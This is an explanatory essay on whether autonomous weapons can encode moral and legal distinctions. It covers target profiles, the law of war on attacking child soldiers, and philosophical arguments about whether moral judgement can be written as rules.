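# Can a targeting system hold moral concepts? Killing, dignity and child soldiers in autonomous weapons

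## What would a weapon have to know to make a moral distinction?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human action. Armed forces have used simple kinds for decades. Governments have discussed newer ones at the United Nations since 2014, but a conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Some objections to these weapons are about error, and others are about whether a weapon can hold the concepts it would need. An army expects a soldier to tell a fighter from a bystander, and most people would also expect the soldier to notice, and to care, that the person in the gunsight is a child. A weapon has only its sensors and what its designers have stored in it, and it is not obvious that designers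 can store the idea of a child.

In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre describes a mission in Afghanistan when he was a US Army Ranger, before he worked on the Pentagon's guidelines for autonomous weapons. Drone Wars' *Book review* dates the mission to 2004. His sniper team had climbed a mountain near the Pakistani border by night to watch for Taliban fighters coming across, and at sunrise the soldiers found that they had very little cover. A girl of about five or six came out with a couple of goats and walked a long loop around them, while she and the soldiers watched each other. They heard the chirp of the radio she was using to report their position. Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left. The gunfight brought out the whole village, and the team eventually had to leave.

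Later the soldiers discussed what they would do if a civilian came across them again. They might hold the person and search for a radio, to learn whether someone had given them away. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. Yet Scharre believes the law of war (formally international humanitarian law, or IHL) allowed them to shoot her, because it sets no minimum age for combatants and she was scouting for the enemy. Lawyers may dispute that reading, but Scharre thinks killing her would have been wrong, and that a machine programmed to obey the law of war would have done it.

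That last conclusion assumes that the machine must attack every lawful target. The law of war tells soldiers whom they must not attack, but it does not order them to shoot everyone else, and a machine that never fired would break none of its rules on targeting. The girl dies only if somebody has also written a decision rule (an instruction that maps a described situation to a permitted, required or forbidden action) that makes every lawful target a required one. Soldiers on a mountaintop go from "may attack" to "must attack" without noticing the difference, but a machine's designer has to settle beforehand whether it must attack whenever it may.

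### From sensor reading to strike

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon does not require the weapon to understand anything. US Department of Defense policy and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* use much the same wording. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "standard view" and point out that it includes even landmines. It excludes a drone that flies itself but waits for a pilot to choose the target. The ICRC also excludes decision-support systems, which are software that proposes or ranks targets but leaves the decision to people.

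Some definitions require more. The British defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it state that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood object that such a strict definition leaves almost nothing to regulate. New Vision's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed on a text in September 2026. That text stays close to the standard view. It refers to identifying, selecting and engaging a target, but not to understanding.

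In 2019 Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, published a model of how an autonomous weapon comes to strike a target. A gunner who fires an artillery shell chooses a place and a time, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon chooses a kind of target and leaves the place and time to a three-stage process: a sensor produces data, a mechanism or program analyses the data, and the weapon applies force if the result matches the target profile. The target profile is a stored description of the sensor readings that trigger a strike.

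An anti-personnel mine has about the simplest profile possible. Its sensor is a pressure plate and its analysis is a spring, which sets off the charge when something heavier than roughly 10 kg presses on the plate. The profile is "weight greater than 10 kg". The designer had enemy soldiers in mind, but a farmer, a large enough goat or a five-year-old child would also set off the mine. An anti-vehicle mine uses the same mechanism with a threshold of around 150 kg, so its profile represents a vehicle only as a heavier weight.

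A drone might carry a camera and an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. The classifier receives each colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels as a list of 921,600 numbers and calculates a score for each category it covers, say "tank", "lorry" and "person". If the score for "tank" stays above a threshold, perhaps 0.9, over several frames, the guidance software steers the drone towards the matching part of the image and the warhead goes off. Lowering the threshold means the drone misses fewer tanks but attacks more things that are not tanks. Article 36 describes the same trade-off for target profiles in general.

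The drone is more complex than a mine, but its user also does not choose the individual thing it will hit. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators in one Russian strike "selected a target category, not a victim".

Most of the autonomous weapons in use in 2026 target objects. The ICRC lists incoming missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships as targets, and says the weapons are generally used where there are no civilians and under the supervision of a person who can intervene. The Phalanx gun on US warships, for example, has a fully automatic mode, and the Israeli Harpy drone can circle for up to two and a half hours in search of a radar. These limits are already loosening. In Ukraine, autonomous drones have killed soldiers near Bakhmut and three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

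### Written rules and trained systems

Machine ethics is the study, in philosophy and computer science, of how to build machines whose own behaviour meets moral standards. Researchers have long distinguished a top-down approach, in which designers write the standards as explicit rules, from a bottom-up approach, in which a system learns them from examples.

An engineer who works with explicit rules writes out the conditions for a strike. For example, the weapon strikes if the object is inside a set area, its radar signature is on a set list, and no hospital lies within 500 metres. A lawyer can read such a rule and argue with it, and a tester can check it clause by clause. The weakness is that the program also applies the rule to cases its author never imagined.

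To build a trained system, engineers collect examples, people label them, and a procedure adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the program's outputs match the labels. Nobody writes the condition, and the system can cope with variety that no rule-writer could list. But it relies on whatever features happened to separate the labelled examples, which may not be the ones the labellers had in mind. If the tanks in the training pictures mostly stand in fields and the lorries mostly stand on roads, the system may classify a vehicle as a tank partly because it is on grass.

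Article 36 notes that when a trained system mistakes something for a target, a human may be unable to see any resemblance between the two, so the commander who launches the weapon has no good way to foresee which objects are at risk. The ICRC goes further and holds that using a weapon whose output its user cannot understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing" and unlawful. On that view, a classifier that keeps learning after launch would probably fall under an existing ban.

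Designers can also combine the two approaches, using a trained classifier to identify the things a written rule refers to. Article 36 gives the general form of such a rule as "Target profile is x, unless the proximity of y or z", where x might be the heat of a vehicle engine and y a red cross on its roof. Such proposals are meant to spare civilians, but Article 36 worries that a list of protected signatures tends to reverse the legal presumption that a person or thing is civilian in cases of doubt. Anything that does not match the list gets no benefit from it, so civilians bear the burden of looking like civilians to a sensor.

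### The law that the weapon's user must apply

Under the principle of *distinction*, parties to a conflict may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A warship qualifies by its nature, whereas a hotel where troops are sleeping qualifies by its use and stops qualifying when they move out.

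*Direct participation in hostilities* is conduct by which a civilian loses protection from attack, for as long as the conduct lasts. Whether an act counts can depend on motive. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to help the enemy is participating, but soldiers may not target one who steals them for personal gain. A person who has surrendered, been captured, or been left defenceless by wounds or sickness is *hors de combat* ("out of the fight") and may not be attacked. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Those who plan or decide on an attack must also take *precautions*. They must do what is feasible to check that the target is lawful and to keep civilian harm low, and they must call off the attack if the target turns out not to be what they thought.

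These assessments are hard even for a soldier who is looking at the target. They are harder with an autonomous weapon because its user has to make them at activation, before anyone knows what will trigger it. The ICRC concludes that a commander must be satisfied in advance about every strike that might occur, across the whole area and for the whole period of operation. The girl with the goats shows how demanding this is, because no single label assigned to her at dawn would have been right all morning. On Scharre's reading, she was a civilian when she left the village and a lawful target while she reported by radio, and she would have been a civilian again once she had put the radio away and gone home.

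Scharre observes that the law of war does not require a human to choose the target. It restricts what happens on the battlefield, so a machine that produced lawful results would satisfy it. The ICRC replies that the rules presuppose human judgement about the particular situation, and that a person who launches an attack cannot hand that judgement to a process. Both sides can accept that an autonomous weapon hunting submarines in the open sea is easier to justify than an armed robot in a city street, but they disagree about whether better technology could ever make the robot as easy to justify.

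### Where the meaning can go missing

A designer who wanted a weapon to leave the girl alone for the same reasons the soldiers did would have to turn a moral concern into a rule, define the rule's terms, and tie those terms to sensor data. Part of the original concern can be lost at each step.

The step from *concern to rule* is difficult because the concern was never a single thing. Scharre's reasons for sparing the girl were that she did not know any better, that someone had pressed her into the task, and that she wanted no part in the war. The law as Scharre understood it mentioned none of these. The soldiers were following an unwritten norm, a moral limit that people observe although no rule given to them states it. One could write it down as "never shoot a child". That rule protects the girl, but it considers only her age and ignores the coercion, so it would not protect a terrified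 adult whom the Taliban had forced to carry the same radio. It also forbids shooting a boy of seventeen who is firing a machine gun at a clinic, and many people who agreed with the soldiers about the girl would hesitate to apply it there. Philosophers use the term codifiability for the general issue of whether anyone can state a moral or legal concept fully as rules that need no further judgement to apply.

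The step from *rule to terms* is difficult because someone has to say what the words cover. Everyone agrees that soldiers must not attack an enemy who is surrendering, but there is no single agreed way to surrender. The ICRC reports that Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, whereas the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. A programmer who had the exact wording of the rule would still not know how the weapon should respond to the flag. More generally, the ICRC holds that the legal definitions of "combatant" and "military objective" cannot easily be "entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". The ICRC is arguing for a ban on weapons that target people, so it may be inclined to find such difficulties, but the white flag is a fair example.

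Other terms can be clearly defined. A child soldier is a person under 18 whom an armed force or group has recruited or used in any role. The age limit is exact, but a camera cannot detect a person's date of birth.

Meaning can be lost between a term and the sensor data used to apply it. The link between a symbol such as "child" and the things it stands for is called its grounding. A weapon that cannot measure age directly has to rely on a proxy, a measurable feature such as height, body proportions or gait. Engine heat is a proxy for "enemy vehicle", but it also matches a bus. Raised arms are a proxy for surrender, but the ICRC warns that a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender and one getting ready to shoulder it may produce similar readings. Article 36 calls the target profile "always only an approximation of intent", and adds that the profile and the intent are more likely to differ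 as the weapon encounters more objects.

How closely a sensor proxy matches the intended target depends a great deal on the target and the place. Scharre gives submarines as an easy case, because a large metal object under water is a military submarine, although it may be one of your own. The ICRC similarly notes that a profile based on the sonar signature and course of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to match a merchant ship, while a profile of the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have borrowed will readily match the same trucks full of fleeing families. A crude proxy can therefore be good enough where nothing else resembles the target, which is why the ICRC would confine these weapons to objects that are military by nature.

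Success at one of these stages does not make up for failure at another. A perfect age detector would not have helped the girl if the weapon's rules never mentioned age, and neither would a humane rule if the system misclassified her as a short adult. If people instead trained the weapon on scenes they had labelled "strike" or "do not strike", they would still be labelling only what the camera recorded. A picture of the mountainside would show a small figure, two goats and possibly a radio, but not that somebody had sent her.

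## May a child who takes part in fighting be attacked?

Scharre thinks the law of war would have let his team shoot the girl with the goats, but that shooting her would have been wrong. Anyone who wants a machine to get such a case right first has to know the right answer, and the lawyers and philosophers who have studied the question disagree.

Few international lawyers have studied this question. René Provost, a law professor at McGill University, writes in an essay republished by the Royal Society of Canada that targeting child soldiers is "something international lawyers would rather not talk about". Soldiers have been less able to avoid the question. In Sierra Leone, a squad of British soldiers hesitated to fire on the West Side Boys, an armed group made up mostly of children, and the group took them prisoner. An assault two weeks later killed between 25 and 150 of the West Side Boys.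 In Sri Lanka, a government aircraft bombed what the government believed was a rebel training camp, reportedly killing 61 minors, most of them girls. The facts are disputed, but the government insisted that a child who took up arms was a target.

### What the treaties leave out

Several treaties set a minimum age for soldiers, and four of the main ones use 15. The two 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, Protocol I for wars between states and Protocol II for civil wars, forbid the parties to recruit children under 15 or let them fight. The Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) uses the same age. The Rome Statute (1998), which set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to recruit children under 15 or use them in hostilities.

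Other treaties set a higher minimum age. The African Charter on the Rights and Welfare of the Child (1990) bans recruiting or using anyone under 18 as a soldier. The 2000 Optional Protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child sets the same age for compulsory recruitment and for use in hostilities. As Birhane explains in *Targeting of Children in Non-International Armed Conflicts*, the protocol also bars armed groups from recruiting anyone under 18, but lets states accept volunteers from 16.

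These rules address the people who put a child into a war and give almost no guidance to a soldier facing that child in combat. Article 77 of Protocol I sets out a general duty to respect and protect children, forbids their recruitment, and gives special protection to children whom the enemy has captured after they fought. Provost points out that it doesn't cover the period when the child is fighting. Birhane finds the same gap in Protocol II. A lawyer therefore has to work out whether the child may be attacked from the general rules on targets, which don't mention age, or from the purpose of the rules that protect children.

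### Does age change who is a target?

Under the general rules, soldiers in a war between states may attack members of the enemy's armed forces at any time, even while they sleep, unless they are hors de combat. The law of civil wars has no category of combatant, so the ICRC has proposed that government forces may also attack at any time a member of an armed group who has a "continuous combat function", meaning that the person's regular job is to fight. Everyone else is a civilian and loses protection from attack only during an act that meets three tests. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations, to kill or injure protected people, or to destroy protected objects; it must cause that harm directly or be an integral part of an operation that does; and the person must be acting in support of one party against another.

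None of this refers to age, and many lawyers think that settles the matter. Birhane cites Sam Pack's 2016 survey of the existing law, which concludes that a child who directly participates in hostilities is by default a lawful target. Under the US Law of War Manual, direct participation likewise "does not depend on that person's age". The ICRC accepts in its guidance that even children too young to be lawfully recruited can lose their protection. Matthew Happold, who wrote a book on child soldiers in international law, writes that they may be "shot, shelled, bombed or bayoneted" by the enemy like any other combatant. Human rights law generally allows lethal force only as a last resort, but the UN Human Rights Committee considers that a killing consistent with the law of war does not violate the right to life.

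The advantage of this position is that soldiers under fire do not have to guess anyone's age, and a bullet from a child's rifle is as dangerous as any other. Its weak point is the word "participation", which courts have also had to define when prosecuting people who recruit children. In 2012 the ICC convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children and using them in hostilities. The judges read participation broadly enough to include couriers, decoys and children doing domestic work near the front, which protects children by making more recruiters guilty. Critics whom Birhane cites warn that if an opposing army used this definition to choose targets, the same children would become targets for carrying food.

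Provost accepts that children can be lawful targets but wants soldiers to meet a higher standard before treating a child as one. Protocol I already requires soldiers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and Provost argues that childhood should itself raise a doubt. Soldiers could attack a child only if the facts clearly showed that the child met the three tests or had a continuous combat function. A child could also leave the fight more easily than an adult. An adult in uniform who runs from a battle may only be falling back to a better position, but Provost would have soldiers assume that a running child has quit.

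The second part of the proposal concerns the means of attack. Protocol I forbids "superfluous injury", and Provost infers that soldiers should wound a child fighter instead of killing, or capture instead of wounding, where that would achieve the same military advantage. In one of Provost's examples, a child in civilian clothes who runs at government troops while firing an AK-47 is a lawful target for lethal force, because less force is unlikely to stop the attack. In another, a drone operator spots a uniformed child rebel asleep against a tree, with a gun on the ground beside him. The operator would have to show that killing the child offers a specific military advantage and that there is no less harmful way to gain it.

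The presumption builds on an existing rule and is fairly modest, since it applies only when the facts are unclear. The duty to use the least harmful means has a weaker basis in law. Lawyers disagree about whether soldiers owe such a duty to any enemy fighter, and Provost's case for a special duty to children relies partly on the moral intuition that deliberately targeting them is a calamity.

In *Targeting Child Soldiers*, Frédéric Mégret, also at McGill, starts from a conference at which someone asked whether the participants would agree to a drone strike on a dangerous child. The answer that seemed to emerge was that killing a child soldier outside actual combat would be legal but immoral. Mégret doubts that law and morality diverge so neatly. The law has for years treated recruiting children as a serious international crime, largely because it exposes them to death, and it would be odd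 if the same law had no more to offer "than a shrug" when an air force bombed a camp full of them. Mégret compares the case to an enemy who hides behind civilians, which is a war crime but does not entirely excuse the attacker who fires anyway.

Mégret would treat child soldiers as non-combatants, even when they are in uniform, except while they take part in hostilities. Under this rule, the sleeping child in Provost's example could not be attacked. Mégret admits that no state practice supports the idea. Provost objects that it does not fit groups such as the West Side Boys, in which children fought as continuously and as ruthlessly as adults.

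The ICC has come close to Mégret's position, although in a different kind of case. It charged Bosco Ntaganda, another Congolese militia leader, with the rape and sexual slavery of child soldiers. In 2014, to decide whether those charges could go to trial, the judges had to ask whether the law still protected the children when they were abused. They held that "mere membership" of an armed group did not prove that a child under 15 was participating in hostilities, since the law forbids the child's presence in the group. Such children lose their protection only while they actually participate.

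Nicholson, in *Do Child Soldiers Remain Civilians?*, argues that if this is right, children under 15 keep their civilian status whatever group they belong to, and opposing forces may attack them only while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. The legal scholar Adil Haque asked whether the same reasoning would protect prisoners of war whom their captors had unlawfully forced to fight, and Nicholson answered that it would. The answer is consistent, but it makes the child's protection depend on unlawful recruitment, which is even harder than age for a soldier to see through a rifle sight. Another reader objected that extra protection would encourage armed groups to use children.

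The ruling gives little support to a rule about who may be attacked, because the judges were dealing with sexual abuse and had not been asked that question. Provost's article on direct attacks against child soldiers, *L'attaque directe d'enfants-soldats en droit international humanitaire* (2018), adds that the only precedent they cited concerned kidnapped children and did not deal with children who had become active members of a group. In 2017 the court's Appeals Chamber let the charges stand on a ground that did not depend on the children's age or civilian status.

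### What Canada tells its soldiers

In March 2017 the Canadian Armed Forces (2017) announced a doctrine on child soldiers, developed after discussions with Roméo Dallaire, a retired general and former senator who campaigns against the use of children in war. Legion Magazine's *Doctrine on child soldiers is first of its kind* quotes several of the doctrine's instructions. Troops should "seek to de-escalate confrontations with child soldiers" wherever possible. If they have to open fire, they should try to engage the adults first, because a unit of children often breaks up once its adult leader is dead or has taken cover. Troops keep the right to defend themselves and must be ready to use deadly force against children to protect themselves or others, "or to accomplish the mission".

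Those last words go beyond self-defence. A Canadian soldier may have to shoot a child who is threatening nobody at that moment but stands between the unit and its objective. The doctrine therefore changes the order and manner of an attack more than it changes who is a target, which puts it closer to Provost's least harmful means than to Mégret's protected status. It is also military policy, and an army can choose restraint without believing that the law demands it. New Zealand's army seems to have done so. According to Provost's 2018 article, its manual appears to spare children under 15, even in a regular army, unless they are participating in hostilities, while an explanatory note suggests that the law of war does not require this.

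Canada's planners wrote the doctrine for people who would hesitate to fire on children. Provost notes that it mentions this reluctance among professional soldiers, and it includes special training before deployment. A weapon has no such reluctance, so designers who used the doctrine would also have to build in the restraint that the planners took for granted.

Later Canadian doctrine, set out in a 2023 doctrine note, deals mainly with stopping armed groups from recruiting children. *Responses to Preventing the Unlawful Recruitment and Use of Children in Conflict* (2024), a short Canadian Armed Forces guide to the note, treats it as a supplement to the 2017 doctrine, which still covers encounters with child soldiers. The guide counts cooks, porters, messengers and spies under 18 as child soldiers if an armed force or group has unlawfully recruited or used them. The term therefore covers many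 children whom nobody may lawfully attack, and it would be a serious mistake for a designer to use "child soldier" as a target category.

### Responsibility and restraint

Under the law of war, whether an enemy soldier may be attacked does not depend on whether he is to blame for fighting. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that morally it does. In *Child Soldiers*, McMahan (2006) imagines slipping someone a drug that makes him do whatever he is told, and then telling him to kill a stranger. Suppose the stranger can save herself by killing either the drugged man or the person who drugged him. Almost everyone would say she should kill the person who drugged him, even though the drugged man is the one attacking her. McMahan concludes that people become *liable* to attack, meaning that an attack would not wrong them, by being morally responsible for an unjust threat. In his view, someone who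 poses a threat without being at all responsible for it is no more liable than a bystander.

McMahan then describes a boy of eight whom armed men force to kill his best friend in front of their village. They abduct him, brutalise and indoctrinate him, and a few years later give him drugs and a light automatic weapon and send him to fight. If he has no capacity left to refuse, he is in the position of the drugged man. Soldiers could justify killing him only as the lesser evil, for example to prevent the victory of an unjust cause. They would also have to accept greater risks to spare children like him, and their commander might have to choose tactics that would lead to more of the soldiers being killed.

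McMahan thinks such cases are not unusual, but he sees reasons to doubt that child soldiers generally lack all responsibility. Even a badly abused child may be able to recognise that indiscriminate killing is wrong, and a soldier of 17 usually has about the same moral capacity as one of 19. He therefore treats child soldiers in general as less responsible than adults, and so less liable to attack. A goal that would justify killing a fully responsible soldier might not justify killing a barely responsible one.

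McMahan also sees an objection to this. If one of two people must die, and one is even slightly responsible for the danger while the other is not responsible at all, it seems fair that the slightly responsible one should die. A soldier with a just cause would then not have to die to spare a child soldier. McMahan suspects that the reason for restraint in such cases is mercy towards children who have hardly had a chance at life, and that this mercy may not be a duty.

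Sutherland (2023), in *The Spectrum of Liability to Defensive Harm*, replies that soldiers do owe children restraint as a matter of justice. Sutherland imagines a child pointing a gun at a soldier, who can either shoot, which is safe for the soldier, or wrestle the child to the ground at a moderate risk of being injured. Sutherland thinks the soldier must wrestle the child, even if it means a broken arm, although the soldier could shoot an adult in the same situation. If the only choice is to kill or be killed, Sutherland agrees with McMahan that the soldier may kill. They disagree about cases where the soldier could spare the child by accepting some risk, and about whether to blame a soldier who shoots instead.

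Both accounts depend heavily on how much a person attacked by a child would risk by showing restraint. If the child threatens only an unmanned weapon, and the weapon is not protecting people, only equipment is at risk. The argument from self-defence then no longer applies, and the shot should be harder to justify on either account. Both accounts also assume that the child is fighting for an unjust cause. On McMahan's theory, nobody is justified in fighting against children on the just side. No army would put that condition in its rules of engagement, since every army believes its own cause is just.

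A separate question is how much a child's death should count when the attacker is aiming at someone else. In *Collateral kids*, Provost and Wijenayake (2024) describe a rebel leader in an isolated house with seven other people, and ask whether it matters legally if the attacking commander learns that six of them are children under ten at a birthday party. The proportionality rule refers only to civilians, and most experts infer that all civilian lives weigh the same. Provost and Wijenayake argue that a child's death must weigh more, because the law already gives children special protection and ranks other things it protects. For example, a war crimes tribunal considered the "great symbolic value" of the Old Bridge at Mostar when assessing an attack. Provost and Wijenayake also interviewed ten current and former members of five countries' armed forces, and found that no one seemed indifferent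 to children among the victims.

Some experts fear that giving some lives more weight will lead to others being given less. Provost and Wijenayake answer that extra weight for children takes nothing from adults and only makes commanders reconsider more attacks. They do not say how much extra weight children should get, which a programmer would need to know. Daniel Reisner, who once headed the Israeli military's international law department, asked for such a figure: "Does one child equal one dead grownup, or does he equal five grownups?" Provost and Wijenayake's argument also leaves out children who fight. The estimate of civilian harm excludes children who are lawful targets, so a child mistakenly classed as one loses protection from direct attack and is also left out of the estimate.

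### Three rules and three children

The disagreements are easier to see when the positions are written as decision rules. Each rule determines only whether soldiers may attack a person, not whether they must.

- *Conduct rule*, after the ICRC's guidance. Soldiers may attack members of a state's armed forces, members of an armed group who have a continuous combat function, and anyone whose present act meets the three tests of direct participation. Age is not an input. Pack's survey and the US manual leave age out too, although the manual, as Provost's 2018 article notes, rejects the idea that a civilian can keep losing and regaining protection.
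- *Presumption rule*, after Provost. If the person may be a child, treat the person as a civilian unless the facts clearly satisfy the conduct rule. Even then, attack only for a definite military advantage that no less harmful means would bring.
- *Under-15 rule*, after Nicholson's reading of Ntaganda. If the person is under 15, ignore membership and function, and attack only during an act that meets the three tests. For everyone else, use the conduct rule.

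Consider three children. The girl with the goats is reporting the soldiers' position by radio. A 16-year-old boy who regularly fights for an armed group is sitting outside a house with a rifle across his knees while nobody is shooting. A 14-year-old girl cooks in the same group's camp and has never fought.

| May soldiers attack? | Conduct rule | Presumption rule | Under-15 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
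| Girl with the radio | Yes, while she reports | No | Yes, while she reports |
| 16-year-old with a rifle | Yes | Only if his role is clear and nothing milder would do | Yes |
| 14-year-old cook | No | No | No |

The girl's report exposes the team to attack, is part of the operation that follows, and helps the Taliban against the Americans, so it plausibly meets all three tests. Some scholars would object that a small child cannot choose to participate, but that objection is irrelevant under the conduct rule. The under-15 rule does not protect her either, since it only disregards membership and she is not a member. Only the presumption rule protects her, because the chirp of a radio is weak evidence of what she was telling anyone. Even with better evidence, the soldiers could have held her and taken the radio.

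The under-15 rule allows an attack on the boy because he is 16. If the rule used the age of 18, from the Optional Protocol, it would protect him until he began to take part in an attack. Both ages come from treaties about recruitment and were not meant to determine when a soldier may fire. Under the presumption rule, the rifle alone does not justify an attack, because a boy may be guarding his family's house. If the boy starts shooting at people and nothing milder will stop him, all three rules allow the soldiers to shoot back.

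All three rules protect the cook, but they would disagree if the facts or definitions changed slightly. Some military lawyers would treat every permanent member of an armed group as a soldier, whatever the person's job, and on that definition the conduct rule would allow an attack on her. It would also allow one if she had enlisted as a cook in a state's army. The under-15 rule, as written, would still protect her in that case, although Nicholson leaves open what happens to children who qualify as combatants. Even when the cook herself may not be attacked, a commander may bomb the camp if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, and on Provost and Wijenayake's argument her death would count for more than an adult cook's.

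Scharre's reasons for sparing the girl were her ignorance and the pressure on her. None of the three rules includes these reasons, but McMahan's theory uses them. A child of five or six is hardly responsible for the threat she poses, but the adult who sent her is. A designer could add responsibility as a condition to any of the rules, but the soldiers on the mountain could only have guessed who had sent the girl and what she understood.

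## Can moral and legal concepts be written down as rules?

Provost's rule for doubtful cases lets soldiers attack a possible child only if the facts "clearly" meet the usual conditions and the attack brings a "definite" advantage. Soldiers can work with such words, but a programmer has to replace them with something a computer can calculate, and the replacement may contain more words of the same kind. Philosophers who doubt codifiability think this never ends, because applying a rulebook of any length still takes judgement. If they are right, working longer on the rulebook will never produce a weapon that can be relied on to spare the girl with the goats.

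Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, turned this doubt into an objection to autonomous weapons. Many objections depend on faults in current technology, such as poor target recognition, which engineers may one day fix. Purves and colleagues wanted one that would hold for any future machine. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out their reasoning as two premises and a conclusion:

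1. Autonomous weapons can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues turn this into an objection to using the weapons by adding a principle from just war theory, the branch of ethics that deals with war. The principle is that those who act in a war must be moral agents, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them.

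They argue only briefly for the premise about machines. Designers program robots with step-by-step instructions, so a robot could have moral judgement only if it could be reduced to such instructions. They cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that no list of instructions could reproduce the tacit knowledge people use to make decisions. They leave open whether moral judgement requires consciousness, practical wisdom or something else, but they think no computer could have what it requires.

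They argue mainly that moral judgement cannot be codified, and they find support even among philosophers who believe in general principles. John Stuart Mill, who based morality on the single principle of promoting happiness, wrote that rules of conduct "cannot be so framed as to require no exceptions". Brad Hooker, who thinks the right act is the one that the best set of rules would allow, accepts that it can take sensitivity and imagination to see whether a rule applies. This is a weaker claim than that no complete set of rules exists, but it would still leave a programmer with rules and no ability to apply them.

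### Why a rulebook might run out

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) how even a simple rule can leave cases undecided. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. Legal terms have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, a feature Hart called their *open texture*. Better drafting cannot remove the fringe, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in the cases they miss. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but they never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy car.

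The word "attack" in the law of war is a current example. Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". If a commander launches a drone that can strike ten times, it is unclear whether that is one attack or ten. The ICRC holds that each strike on a newly selected target is a separate attack and has to be lawful on its own. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that the attack is the commander's act, because a weapon only executes a process and cannot attack anyone.

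Wood imagines an enemy headquarters where five to ten civilians work as cleaners and secretaries. A bomb would kill everyone inside. An armed drone would recognise uniforms reliably, but it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, and it would probably shoot three to five of the civilians. On Wood's reading, the commander is attacking the headquarters with either weapon, the civilian deaths are incidental, and the law requires the commander to choose the drone because it kills fewer civilians. On the ICRC's reading, the drone's shot at a secretary is an attack on a civilian. The 1977 definition does not settle which reading is correct.

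Hart thought, however, that most cases fall in a rule's core, and that rules could not guide anyone otherwise. Open texture therefore gives little reason to doubt that a machine could follow a rule in clear cases. The machine could also hold its fire in doubtful cases, provided it could tell that they were doubtful.

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of *particularism*, objects to moral principles themselves. Particularism is the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles. A feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. If you lend me a book, I normally have a reason to return it to you. But if I discover that you stole it from a library, Dancy thinks I have no reason at all to do so. Similarly, a rifle in someone's hands is usually a reason to treat them as a threat, but if they are holding it out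 by the barrel to give it up, it is part of the evidence of surrender. A designer therefore cannot give each feature a fixed weight and add up the weights.

This is a good argument against fixed weights but a weaker one against rules, since a rule can include combinations of features. The rule "Return what you borrow, unless the lender stole it" covers the library book case. The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have made this point against particularists. A particularist will answer that the exception has exceptions too and that there is no reason to expect the list to end, though nobody has proved that it is endless.

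John McDowell's argument concerns *thick* concepts such as cruelty, which both describe an act and judge it. Pulling the wings off a fly is cruel, and so is mocking a stammer or letting a prisoner believe that his family is dead. Physically, these acts have almost nothing in common. McDowell thinks only someone who shares the concern behind the word can see what unites them. An outsider could memorise every act people had called cruel and still not know whether the next one was cruel. In a passage quoted by Philosophical Disquisitions, McDowell says that if someone tried to write the concept out as a code, cases would turn up where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong".

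Some terms in the law of war look thick in this sense. Calling harm "excessive" or injury "superfluous" judges it as well as describing it, whereas "heavier than 150 kg" only describes. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith have argued against particularism that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new cases, so there must be some pattern to learn. McDowell can answer that the learners are human beings who already care about suffering. Neither side can settle by philosophical argument alone whether a learner without that concern would find the pattern.

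### Surrender

Surrender is a useful test because the rule is short and almost everyone accepts it. Protocol I protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A programmer would begin by listing the ways of expressing that intention.

To surrender, soldiers on foot may lay down their weapons and raise their hands, hoist a white flag or call out. A tank crew usually turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out onto the tank or stands beside it. A submarine crew may send a message by underwater telephone, or surface and fly a white flag while the sailors go on deck or take to the boats. Experts disagree about whether aircraft have a surrender signal. Wood, relying on an ICRC commentary, says that a pilot can surrender by waggling the wings, but Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*,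 writes that air-to-air combat has no widely agreed way to surrender. States also disagree about whether a white flag means surrender or a request to talk.

Sparrow thinks a program could not recognise surrender just by holding a long list of surrender signals, even with a different list for each enemy. The signals vary from place to place and between kinds of unit, and the two sides may understand them differently, so recognising surrender depends on recognising what someone intends. On Sparrow's account, surrendering soldiers intend to stop fighting and put themselves under the enemy's control, and they want the enemy to see this. They also intend to make it so plain that an enemy who failed to see it would be negligent or unreasonable.

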